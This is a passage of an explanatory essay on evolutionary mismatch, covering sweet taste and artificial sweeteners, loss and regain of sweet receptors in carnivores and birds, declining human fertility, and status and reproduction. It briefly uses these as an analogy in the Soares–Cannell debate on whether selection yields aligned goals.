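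Gracner and colleagues compared people conceived shortly before the end of rationing with people conceived shortly after. Those who had spent their earliest life under rationing were about 35% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes and about 20% less likely to develop high blood pressure. When they did develop these conditions, diabetes began about four years later and high blood pressure about two years later. Both groups came from UK Biobank, a health database that recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010, according to *Dietary sugar exposure in early life*. By then, people born around the end of rationing were in their fifties, and almost all of the women had finished having children. Gracner's study measures the effect of sugar in pregnancy and infancy, when someone else was choosing the food, so a person's own taste for sweetness could do more or less harm than the study found.

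Illness at 60 can still reduce inclusive fitness if it stops someone from helping relatives. As an invented example, suppose a woman's early death from a diet-related disease means that 0.2 fewer of her grandchildren survive. Her relatedness to a grandchild is one quarter, so her inclusive fitness falls by 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Having 0.1 fewer children of her own would reduce it by the same amount, since 0.1 × 0.5 is also 0.05. In a rich country, where nearly all children survive with or without a grandmother, the real loss is probably much smaller.

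Obesity could reduce fitness earlier in life. Van der Steeg and colleagues followed 3,029 couples who were having trouble conceiving (*Obesity affects spontaneous pregnancy chances in subfertile, ovulatory women*, 2008). Above a body mass index of 29, each additional unit was associated with about a 4% lower rate of natural pregnancy. But a couple who take longer to conceive may still have as many children as they wanted. Byars, Ewbank and colleagues studied long-running health records from Framingham, Massachusetts (*Natural selection in a contemporary human population*, 2010). They found that heavier women had slightly more children over their lives, and predicted that the women's descendants would be slightly stouter. That correlation has several possible causes (pregnancy itself can add weight), but one would expect the opposite correlation if obesity greatly reduced family size.

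The connection between sweet liking and obesity is weak, too. In the twin study, body mass index did not correlate significantly with liking for the sugar solution, and the correlation between that liking and how often people ate low-fat sugary foods was only 0.11 to 0.13. The covariance in Price's equation between fitness and liking for sweetness might now be slightly negative, zero or slightly positive. Sweetness is clearly a proxy, and following it can damage health, but there is little evidence that it is a departure from fitness in the strict sense.

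Sucralose separates sweetness from energy about as completely as possible, so it is an excellent example of mismatch. But someone who already has plenty to eat loses no fitness by drinking something without calories, and may gain a little if the drink replaces a sugary one. A starving person who chose the diet drink over the ordinary one would be making a mistake by the standard of fitness.

### Cats and other carnivores

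Humans are one species, so their shared taste for sweetness can't show whether selection would produce it again. Other lineages are closer to repeated trials and may also be a better comparison for AI models from separate developers.

Cats don't prefer sweetened water to plain water. In *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2005) found the likely reason in the gene for T1R2. The cat's version lacks 247 letters of DNA, which garbles the instructions after the gap and soon ends them prematurely. Six other house cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same gap, so they presumably inherited it from a common ancestor. The gene for T1R3 is intact, as one would expect in a meat eater, because T1R3 also combines with a third protein, T1R1, to form the receptor for amino acids, which give meat its savory taste.

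Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether cats lost the receptor before or after they gave up plants. In *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, Wolsan and Sato (2022) looked at the wider order of carnivores, which includes dogs, bears, seals and otters, and predicted from feeding habits alone which species would still have a sweet receptor. All 11 species whose diets contain a fair amount of plants or insects (insects can be quite sugary) had kept it. Of the 32 that live mainly on other animals, such as fish or shellfish, or that swallow food whole, 27 had lost it. Many of the 27 inherited the loss from a shared ancestor, so they aren't 27 independent cases, but the family tree shows 11 separate losses.

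As far as anyone knows, tasting sweetness did these animals no harm. Selection had stopped removing broken copies of a gene they no longer used, and eventually a broken copy spread by chance. The five species that kept the receptor despite their diets may simply not have lost it yet, or may use its proteins for something other than taste. Some biologists doubt the link with diet because of such mismatches, and *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids* offers chance and time as an explanation. Although this could explain why almost any species had kept a useless receptor, it could not explain the loss of the receptor in a species that ate a lot of sugar. Wolsan and Sato found no such species.

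### How hummingbirds got sweetness back

Birds have no T1R2, which their dinosaur ancestors probably lost. Chickens show no preference for sugar, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar and can tell it from water within a quarter of a second.

In *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014) put bird taste receptors into cultured cells to find out how hummingbirds taste sugar. The savory receptor, made of T1R1 and T1R3, responded to amino acids but not sugars when it came from a chicken or from a swift, the hummingbird's closest relative. The hummingbird's version responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose. When the team replaced the sugar-binding region of the hummingbird's T1R3 with the corresponding region from the chicken's, the receptor stopped responding to sugar. Putting back 19 of the hummingbird's amino acids restored the response, but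 the smaller sets they tried did not. Sensitivity to sugar evidently required many changes, which evolved in the 42 to 72 million years since hummingbirds split from swifts.

Songbirds came to taste sugar through a separate change to the same savory receptor early in their history, according to *Early origin of sweet perception in the songbird radiation* (2021). The Max Planck Society's *Songbirds like it sweet* reports that the ability persisted even in species that don't rely mainly on sugary food. A taste for sugar has therefore arisen at least three times, in early vertebrates (with T1R2), in hummingbirds and in songbirds. But both groups of birds started with the savory receptor, which they had inherited from a common ancestor, and since they lacked T1R2, it was probably the easiest thing to adapt.

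When sugar is worth finding, selection can produce a liking for it by more than one route, and the route still matters outside the conditions in which the liking evolved. Baldwin and colleagues offered captive and wild hummingbirds several substances that people find sweet. The birds drank erythritol, which has almost no calories, as readily as sugar. They strongly preferred sugar to aspartame, which doesn't activate the receptor they use to taste sugar. Sucralose does activate it, yet the birds shook their heads and often spat it out, as they do with bitter plant chemicals, so some other taste receptor probably overrode the signal from the sweet one. A person can therefore mistake any of the three for a source of energy, while a hummingbird makes that mistake only with erythritol.

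## Population records: sex, contraception and family size

A sweet tooth may barely reduce people's fitness, but having fewer children reduces it much more, because fitness is mostly a matter of how many children a person has. Birth records cover a large part of humanity, and some follow families for generations.

### Sex without conception

For most of human history, people could have descendants without setting out to. The desire for sex led to pregnancy often enough, and a fondness for infants kept many babies alive. Both drives are proxies for genetic fitness. Reliable contraception lets people satisfy the first without reproducing, much as sucralose lets them taste sweetness without taking in energy.

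According to a policy brief from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025), 871 million people used modern contraceptives in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. Among women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy, nearly 78% used a modern method, up from about 70% in 1994. In sub-Saharan Africa the share nearly doubled, from 29% to 57%.

People could weaken the link between sex and children long before that. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of contraceptive herbs. Withdrawal and abstinence need no equipment. So contraception arrived less suddenly than sucralose, and selection has had some time to respond to it.

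### How family size fell

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if a single year's birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. The world's rate fell from 4.8 in 1970 to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024, according to UN DESA's *World Fertility 2024* (2025). At a rate of about 2.1, each generation replaces itself, provided few people die young. The rate is now below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, and those 131 hold 68% of the world's people.

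The UN projects a world fertility rate of 2.23 children per woman this year, as listed in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, and expects the rate to reach 2.1 in 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already. Their abstract, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a model of 236 countries since 1950 in which 219 of the country trends point down and none is leveling off. The two views are closer than they seem, because the replacement level for the whole world is somewhat above 2.1, since more girls die young in poor countries.

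A single year's fertility rate can mislead when women postpone having children. Japan's was 1.2 in 2023, but UN DESA puts the lifetime average for Japanese women born in 1984 at 1.5 children. The lifetime average is what matters for fitness, and it has fallen too. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that it has not recovered anywhere it has become low. More women have no children, and mothers have smaller families.

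In Europe and North America, much of the decline in fertility came before modern contraceptives. Most European countries began this decline in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finnish mothers. By historians' estimates, the total fertility rate of white Americans was about 7 in 1800 and a little over 2 in the mid-1930s, a quarter of a century before the contraceptive pill went on sale. Couples married later, used withdrawal or early condoms, abstained, or ended pregnancies. In Latin America and eastern Asia, the decline began later, when better methods of birth control were available, and went much faster.

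So the condom and the pill can't be the whole explanation. They make it easier to stop at two children, but people must first want two rather than six. The UN report attributes smaller families mainly to two developments. As economies industrialized, more children survived, each child cost more to raise, and large families brought fewer benefits. New ideas about family size also spread from person to person. People had apparently never evolved a desire for many children strong enough to withstand these developments.

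The direction of the change is biologically surprising, because animals generally have more young when food is plentiful. People in industrial countries have more calories and do less physical work than their ancestors, yet *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* notes that they have much smaller families than people in small-scale societies without contraception.

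### Whether small families pay off later

A small family could still be good for fitness if it gave each child a large enough advantage. If a couple has *n* children and each of them has *g*(*n*) children, the couple has *n* × *g*(*n*) grandchildren. Parents who stop at two children rather than four break even only if each child has twice as many children as they would have had in the larger family, or if the advantage appears in a later generation.

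Some families did face a trade-off between how many children they had and how well those children fared. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In landless families, but not landowning ones, extra births brought diminishing returns because a smaller share of the children survived to have children themselves. In rural Aragón, according to *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data*, parents who deliberately stopped having children raised taller sons and daughters. Height is a good sign that a child ate well, but it doesn't show that these parents had more grandchildren.

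According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that modern small families may be adaptive, because an economy that rewards long schooling gives parents more to gain by concentrating their money and attention on a few children. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioral ecologists, by contrast, assumed from low fertility and widespread childlessness that people in industrial countries don't maximize fitness, which may be partly why they studied those people so little.

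In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested the adaptive explanation using Swedish records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants, covering four generations in all. People who had few children had descendants with more education and higher incomes, and this benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. But having few children did not lead to more descendants in later generations. The number of children someone had strongly predicted how many descendants they had in the long run.

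This is strong evidence against the idea that small families are adaptive, at least in modern Sweden. It also explains why the idea is attractive, since parents who limit their families do get descendants with better jobs. James Boone and Karen Kessler argued in 1999 that high status might be adaptive because it helps families survive rare disasters in which poorer families die out. Four generations of peaceful Swedish history can't rule that out, but such a disaster would have to kill poorer families much more often than richer ones to make up for halving the number of children.

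Gert Stulp and Louise Barrett were more cautious in their 2016 review, *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*. They objected to simple claims that modern people behave maladaptively, and stressed that couples respond to their circumstances, especially to economic insecurity. Most of the studies they found that followed people over time linked greater wealth to more children. However, they accepted that fertility seems to be lower than the level that would maximize fitness. Couples may therefore adjust family size in the right direction when their circumstances change, but still have too few children to maximize fitness.

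One possible explanation for low fertility is that parents have inherited a tendency to keep investing in a child for as long as the child benefits. Among foragers, further investment stopped helping fairly soon, and it was then better to have another baby. In a wage economy, there is always another year of education or another tutor to pay for. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* notes that this investment is potentially unlimited, and classes the explanation among those in which low fertility is not adaptive. If the explanation is right, care for children, the second of the two old proxies for fitness, now helps to reduce the number of children people have.

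Helping relatives is unlikely to make up the difference. People are half as closely related to a niece or nephew as to a son or daughter, so someone who forgoes two children would have to bring about four nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have existed to compensate. Few people can do that in a country where their siblings mostly want only one or two children, even if they provide a lot of childcare.

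### Differences between families

Nearly every country has moved in the same direction, but couples within a country still differ a good deal in how many children they have. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes a cohort of Chilean women past childbearing age who had an average of 2.67 children. Two was the most common number, but some women had none and the highest number was 13. In Japan, more than a quarter of women born around 1970 have no children.

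The number of children people want varies less. UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health, surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries. Two children was the most common ideal in every country, chosen by 38% of women and 35% of men, according to Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?*. In Nigeria, where the fertility rate is 4.3, only 21% of women wanted four or more. A review of 113 surveys in China found that more than half of people preferred two children, 30% preferred one and fewer than 10% preferred three or more.

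Many people have fewer children than they want. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) reports that about one in five people in the same survey expected to miss their desired number. An Australian study from 2004, cited by UN DESA, found that men's ideal number of children averaged 2.4 and women's 2.5, when the fertility rate was about 1.8. Some Australians fell short of their ideal because they hadn't found a partner, couldn't conceive or couldn't afford a larger home. But even an ideal of 2.5 is far below what is possible. Married women among the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America that rejected contraception, averaged about ten children in the mid-twentieth century.

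The shared fraction *S* depends heavily on the target, as it did with the sugar in a drink. The standard deviation among the Chilean women was 1.36, for a variance of about 1.85. If six children would have been best for the average woman's fitness, the shared miss is 3.33, its square is about 11.1, and *S* is 11.1/(11.1 + 1.85), or 0.86. If four would have been best, *S* is 0.49. The best number surely differed from one woman to another. Some of the variance also comes from infertility and accidents rather than from differences in what women wanted, so *S* is too low as a measure of shared motives.

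Religion accounts for some of the largest differences in family size. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel average more than six children. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States that avoids much modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years, because they have large families and most of their children stay. At that rate they would match the present population of the United States in a little under 200 years. That projection is not very reliable, because even strict communities can change. The Hutterites' birth rate, for example, has fallen a long way since the 1950s.

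Outside such groups, the number of children people have correlates only weakly with the number their parents had, typically between 0.1 and 0.2 in rich countries today. A correlation of 0.15 means that parents' family size accounts for about 2% of the variation in their children's. The correlation was often close to zero before fertility fell, perhaps because couples who don't limit their families have less opportunity to act on an inherited or learned preference.

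### How quickly selection could respond

Selection can act on even a weak resemblance between parents and children. In the Chilean cohort, the average woman had 2.67 children, but the average child had a mother with about 3.4, because large families supply more of the next generation. Price's equation gives the size of this difference. Fitness and the trait are both the number of children here, so their covariance is just the variance, 1.85. Dividing that by the mean of 2.67 gives a difference of about 0.7.

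If children resemble their mothers in family size with a slope of 0.15, that difference of 0.70 raises the next generation's average by about 0.10. A population averaging 1.5 children would need six such increases to get back to 2.1, which would take about 170 years at 28 years per generation, assuming each gain lasts and nothing else changes. Changes in society lowered the world's fertility rate by 2.6 between 1970 and 2024, or about two generations, which is more than ten times as fast as this kind of selection could raise it.

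Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) compared the DNA of 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome associated with either the number of children or childlessness. Many of these affect the timing of puberty or menopause, sex hormones, or diseases such as endometriosis. So some of the variants that selection now favors probably make it easier to conceive without making people want children more.

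Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) gave Icelanders a score that added up many genetic variants associated with staying longer in education. People with high scores had fewer children and had them later, even compared with people who had the same amount of schooling. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take about 1,000 years. The score includes only some of the relevant genetic effects, and Kong and colleagues thought the true rate might be two or three times as high, in which case the same fall would still take more than 300 years.

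The Icelandic result also shows that selection favors whatever traits are currently associated with having more children, which need not include wanting what is good for fitness. One such trait might be a stronger longing for babies, but it might equally be a tendency to have a first child early, a dislike of school or carelessness with contraceptives. Centuries of selection could therefore bring the number of children back up while leaving people with a new set of proxies for fitness.

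Several researchers have argued that fertility is likely to rebound because family size is partly heritable. Oskar Burger and John DeLong (2016) criticized demographers for assuming that low fertility is permanent. They argued that some people always have larger families and pass on part of whatever made them do so. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) replaced the UN's assumption that fertility in rich countries tends toward a fixed long-term average with a model in which fertility is heritable. In their model, children from large families make up a growing share of the population, so fertility rises.

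Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) found in a model that low fertility can last. In the model, people can learn lifestyles either from their parents or from others. A lifestyle that leads to few children first spreads by imitation, then declines because its followers leave fewer children to copy them. Fertility would then recover if no new lifestyles of this kind appeared. If they keep appearing, each one can draw in people from large families before fertility has recovered much.

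Population records show no sign of a rebound so far. Geruso and Spears found none in completed family size, and UN DESA considers a return to 2.1 within 30 years very unlikely in countries with very low fertility. This is only weak evidence against the models, because 30 years is about one generation, and on the figures above, one generation of selection would add about a tenth of a child. At that rate, selection would take a long time to restore fertility, and new technology and customs may change the conditions again in the meantime.

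### Eight billion people

Cannell thinks this evidence is beside the point, because evolutionary success is measured by the number of copies of human genes, and there are 8.3 billion people. He puts humanity's success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. That is about right for chimpanzees, which probably number a few hundred thousand. He also argues that if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier species that built cities and then died out, but they have found none.

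Cannell was responding to Nate Soares, who wrote in 2022 that selection for genetic fitness did not make people pursue it, and that once people could reason about fitness they invented condoms instead. Cannell argues that a collection of proxies was a better design than a mind that pursues fitness directly, because a brain running on about 20 watts can't calculate the genetic consequences of every meal. He adds that some people, such as nobles concerned with their bloodlines, do seem to aim at having descendants, and that such people would become more common if the other drives failed too often.

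He and TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous critic, continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell put his case there in symbols. Human brains have been changing the world for about 10,000 years according to their own goals *B*, and turned an early world *W*₀ into the present one:

*W*ₜ = opt(*W*₀, *B*)

Evolution's measure of this world, *E*(*W*ₜ), is very large because there are so many people. He concludes that whatever the difference between *B* and *E* is, it can't have done much harm.

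TekhneMakre had already objected, in the comments on Cannell's post, that selection doesn't favor a large total population. As in Sotala's example of bushes that grow trunks, a gene that gives its carriers an edge over their neighbors can spread through a whole species even if it lowers everyone's reproduction, and the species may die out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, though it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups and works against genes that lower everyone's reproduction. Group selection can do this, but in sexually reproducing animals, selection between individuals is usually much stronger, and TekhneMakre seems right that it was the main force in the evolution of human brains.

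A large population is also poor evidence of what its members want. Another commenter proposed total body mass as a measure of evolutionary success, and noted that cattle outweigh people because people breed them for food. That doesn't show that cattle are trying to spread their genes. The explanation for the size of the human population is partly similar. Billions of people are alive because their parents and grandparents wanted food, health and living children, and modern farming and medicine provided them. Those desires were very good proxies for fitness. Meanwhile, the same people were having fewer births each, and annual births worldwide have been below their 2012 peak of 146 million.

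Cannell points out that failure to reproduce is normal for individuals. In many species most individuals leave no young, and selection depends on such failures. TekhneMakre replied by asking whether a childless person would have had children if they had tried. A healthy couple who use contraception for 20 years clearly could have, unlike a stag that loses every fight and has no better option. The earlier definition of a departure from fitness and the example of sperm banks both support TekhneMakre here.

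TekhneMakre and Cannell agreed that people differ in how strongly they pursue descendants. TekhneMakre accepted that a few seem to put this above nearly everything else, including some extremely prolific sperm donors and perhaps women who freely choose to have a dozen children. Cannell suggested Elon Musk, who has many children, as another example. TekhneMakre replied that a man really trying to maximize his number of children would donate sperm.

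What people want is a separate question from how many people there are or how many children each one has. Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served your genes better. Most people would refuse, without estimating how many grandchildren they would have. Parents' love for their children is the best candidate for a motive that matches fitness, but Soares doubts that parents care about their children's genomes as such. If the children could somehow continue to live without DNA, few parents would think they had lost nearly everything of value.

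During the dialogue, TekhneMakre dropped the part of the original argument that described people as misaligned with evolution's wishes, because evolution doesn't plan or prefer any long-term future. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for the narrower claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a planner that pursues another. The population records and the billions of people Cannell cites are compatible with this claim. His evidence instead supports the conclusion that pursuing proxies can serve the original standard well for a very long time.

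Cannell's last argument concerns averages. He holds that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is badly off target, because their errors cancel. That is true of the individual errors *e*ᵢ. If *N* people have independent errors, the squared miss of their average is expected to be

*b*² + Var(*e*)/*N*

With the earlier values of 3 for *b* and 4 for Var(*e*), it falls from 13 for one person to 9.04 for 100, and adding more people can't bring it below 9. Averaging would help if some couples wanted far too many children for their fitness and others far too few. But most people in UNFPA's survey wanted about three children or fewer, and surveying another 14,000 would probably produce the same result.

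## Field studies: the drive for status

People want others to look up to them, and some work for decades to achieve it. Like the sex drive and a fondness for infants, this desire used to help people leave descendants. Anthropologists have counted the children of hunters, herders and headmen to find out how much status helped men reproduce. Economists and demographers can now make a similar comparison in rich countries, using tax and birth registers.

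### Prestige and dominance

Anthropologists distinguish between two kinds of status, prestige and dominance. A village may defer to one man because he knows where to find game, which is prestige, and to another because he is violent, which is dominance. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, define prestige by the ability to benefit others and dominance by the ability to harm them. They note that the two are hard to separate in practice. A man's size, for example, may both frighten his rivals and make him a welcome ally.

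Psychologists often use "status" to mean only prestige. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to them. A supervisor who got the job through an uncle has power because he can fire people, but he may have no status. Someone can also be well liked without having much status. People only have to seem useful to gain status, so someone who is confident but incompetent can gain quite a lot of it.

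### The case for a basic motive

Several well-known lists of basic human motives leave out status, and some psychologists think people seek it only because they want others to accept them. Anderson and colleagues argue that the desire for status is a motive in its own right. They set four criteria for calling any motive fundamental. Satisfying the motive must affect long-term well-being or health, and the motive must drive many kinds of behavior. It can't be a by-product of another motive, and it must operate across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

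They derived nine predictions from these criteria, any of which could have failed. Evidence that people gain and lose status with "cool indifference" would count heavily against the theory, as would evidence that status adds nothing to the well-being of people who already feel accepted.

In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighborhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status were about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. When business students graduated and took jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status.

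People also make sacrifices for status. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title. Some people avoid asking for help because it might make them look less competent, even though asking a favor can make others like them more. This suggests that they don't want status only in order to be liked.

The best evidence that the drive for status is universal comes from a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which people who felt more respected tended to have greater well-being in every region. But the survey measured respect by asking people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and cheerful people may be more likely to answer yes to both. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other cross-cultural research is scarce.

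A desire for status could be universal without being inherited. High status brings influence and better access to scarce resources in every society, so people everywhere might learn to want it. Researchers can't rule out learning as Steiner did with sugar, by testing babies before their first meal, because any adult they test has already lived among other people. The case for an evolved motive therefore depends partly on whether status helped people reproduce.

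### Status and children in small-scale societies

Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 statistical associations from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. The studies measured men's status by physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. They measured reproductive success by surviving children, births, child deaths, number of mates, or traits of a man's wife, such as her age.

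The overall correlation was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between men. For the number of surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, the association was about 0.30 in polygynous societies and 0.19 in monogamous ones.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that status was associated with men's reproduction about as strongly among foragers (0.18) as among people who tend garden plots (0.17) and farmers who use plows (0.18). The association was 0.29 among herders, but that figure comes from only 15 results and did not differ significantly from the others. They therefore found no sign that status mattered little for reproduction until people took up farming and herding, even though many foragers share food and gang up on anyone who tries to order them about. Modern foragers may not live quite as ancestral ones did, but the result makes it more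 plausible that status helped men reproduce long before there were kings with harems.

Men's status was associated mainly with having more mates and more births, and much less with their children's survival. In monogamous societies, high-status men tended to have wives who were more productive or had shorter gaps between births, while in polygynous societies, their children were slightly less likely to die.

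Rank is much more strongly associated with mating success in other male primates than in men. The association was 0.80 in nonhuman primates on the transformed scale that von Rueden and Jaeggi used, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. For men, it was only 0.13 to 0.20. This may be partly because people are good at forming alliances against a bully. Rules about marriage probably matter too. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* reports that, across 90 human populations, reproductive inequality hardly varied with how people got their food, although farmers and herders can accumulate much more wealth than foragers. It suggests that norms favoring monogamy limited the inequality.

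High-status men had a similar reproductive advantage whether their status came from formidability, hunting skill, wealth or political leadership. These results fit the anthropologist William Irons's 1979 proposal that most societies define success as whatever makes reproduction more likely. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane, who hunt and garden in the Bolivian Amazon, both dominant and prestigious men had more children within marriage and more affairs, but only prestige was associated with fewer child deaths.

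These studies measured how much status men had, not how much they wanted it. For selection to favor the desire for status, men who wanted it more must have tended to get more of it, and the desire must have been partly heritable. Both conditions seem likely, but a correlation between status and number of children doesn't establish either. The analysis also omitted women, and anthropologists have studied women's pursuit of status much less than men's.

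### Vining's puzzle

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining reviewed evidence from modern urban societies and found that richer and more successful people generally had fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining called this mismatch between success and reproduction the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, which explained social behavior by its effects on fitness.

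The anthropologist Daniel Pérusse thought the answer might lie in sex. Pérusse, in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), asked French-speaking men in Quebec about their partners and how often they had sex, then estimated how many conceptions would have followed without contraception. If *p* is the chance of conception each time and a man has sex *k* times with a given partner, his potential conceptions are

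*C* = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]

where Σ means adding up the result for each partner. With *p* at 3%, a man who has sex 100 times with one woman gets a score of 0.95. If he has sex ten times with each of ten women, he gets 2.6. The formula rewards variety because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again.

The men's status had a correlation of zero with their actual number of children, but 0.16 with their potential conceptions. Among unmarried men in their thirties, the correlation between status and potential conceptions was 0.63. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children if contraception and monogamy did not prevent it.

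The sociologist Satoshi Kanazawa accepted the idea but criticized the data. In *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?* (2003), he pointed out that Pérusse had recruited his 433 men through students' acquaintances, and that some of the subgroups had as few as eight members. Pérusse's claim that status explained up to 62% of the variation in potential fertility can't apply to the whole sample, because the correlation there was 0.16, which explains less than 3%.

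Kanazawa repeated the test with a national survey of Americans. Men with higher incomes reported slightly more sexual partners and more frequent sex. Income had almost no relation to number of children, with a correlation of −0.02 among about 12,000 men. This only modestly supports Pérusse's explanation, because the effects on sexual behavior were small and men may exaggerate. The survey also recorded income around the time of the interview, which can be a poor guide to lifetime earnings.

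### What the registers show

Swedish tax records solve that last problem. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022), by the demographer Martin Kolk, added up the yearly incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 and compared the totals with the number of children they had. Men in the lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5 children, and men in the higher groups well over 2. The few men with very high incomes had the most, averaging nearly 3.5 for those born in 1940 and nearly 2.5 for later cohorts.

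For Swedish women, the relationship between income and number of children reversed within a generation. Women with very low incomes had the most children among those born in 1940 but the fewest among those born in 1960. Government payments to mothers account for some of this change. When Kolk, in *Income and fertility*, counted only income from work, the relationship became positive only for women born in the 1970s.

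Bratsberg, Kotsadam and Walther (2021), in *Male Fertility*, found that 72% of the lowest-earning twentieth of Norwegian men in recent cohorts were childless, compared with 11% of the highest-earning twentieth. The same problems, such as poor social skills, may keep some men from both jobs and partners. To test whether low earnings themselves reduce fertility, the researchers compared men whose employers went bankrupt with brothers whose employers did not. Fifteen years later, the men whose employers had gone bankrupt had fewer children and were less likely to have a partner. By a rough calculation, lower earnings caused about half of the relationship between income and fertility.

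The findings on education are less uniform. Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues compared four Nordic countries in *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries* and found that better-educated men continued to have more children. Better-educated women used to have fewer, but that difference had disappeared everywhere except Finland. *Education, Other Socioeconomic Characteristics Across the Life Course, and Fertility* reports that the relationship for men in other Western countries ranges from positive to negative. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that in Japan, male graduates were more likely than other men to be fathers in nearly every cohort, while female graduates born between 1956 and 1970 had fewer children than other women.

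Vining's puzzle is therefore partly solved, at least for men in Scandinavia, where more successful men still tend to have more children. Kolk's long income histories show this relationship, which a single year's income could hide. For women, and for men in some other countries, the puzzle was real for much of the twentieth century.

### How far status seeking departs from fitness

A Swedish man who works his way out of the lowest income group will probably raise his expected number of children, mainly because he becomes more likely to find a partner. His ambition is therefore not a departure from genetic fitness, and it may be one of his better proxies for fitness.

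But even among Sweden's richest men born after 1940, the average number of children was only about half the world's fertility rate in 1970. These men could have supported far more children, but they spent the money on other things, such as boats. Now that a man can have mates without having children, much of the lost fitness comes from how people use their status rather than from their desire for it.

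Pursuing status sometimes leads people to have fewer children. The years a person spends in training and early promotion are often the best years for having children, and this affects women more because their fertility declines earlier. Parents may also keep their families small to preserve the family's position. The clearest case is probably a Catholic priest, who can earn the deep respect of his parish in a career that usually forbids him to marry. Researchers can't tell from income registers how common such cases are, because income is only one source of status.

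### One drive, many pursuits

People generally give status to those who seem able to help with the group's goals, so the traits that earn it vary from group to group. Anderson and colleagues describe a university research group in which technical skill, not income, determined status. They also report that people in the United States tend to seek status by emphasizing competence, while Latin Americans tend to emphasize generosity. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, Central African foragers who accumulate little property, the men with several wives tended to be those whom others favored in gift-giving games.

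People also differ in how much status they want. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted to rank first or second in their group. When researchers asked people about their own groups, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Anderson and colleagues explain that people often choose a lower rank because they think the group expects it of them. That probably accounts for some of the lower choices, but people who give way so readily may also care less about rank. Experience can also change how much status people want. When researchers told randomly chosen participants that they were highly respected, those participants became more concerned about receiving respect in the negotiation that followed.

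Whether people's pursuits look alike therefore depends on how they are described. "Wants respect" fits nearly everyone, while "wants to win pigeon races" fits very few. If both pursuits lead people to have fewer children, the loss looks systematic under the first description and idiosyncratic under the second. Someone who knew only that people want respect could predict that a stranger would resent a public insult, but couldn't predict how he spent his weekends without knowing whose respect he wanted.

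An experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe shows how surroundings affect the way people seek status. Researchers heightened some participants' desire for status in a business setting. Those participants then rated themselves more highly on intelligence and teamwork, but not on athletic or artistic ability. Something similar has happened on a larger scale among the Tsimane, whose men still earn prestige by hunting and speaking well but can now also earn it by knowing how to get market goods and find their way around town.

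## Surveys and twin studies: how far individual values differ

A man who races pigeons and a man who leads a church may both want respect, but they probably differ in how much they care about pleasure, safety, obedience and the welfare of strangers. Psychologists call such broad goals values, and have asked people in dozens of countries to rate how important each one is to them. The ratings show how much people agree, and twin studies give some idea of why they differ.

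### Ten values in a circle

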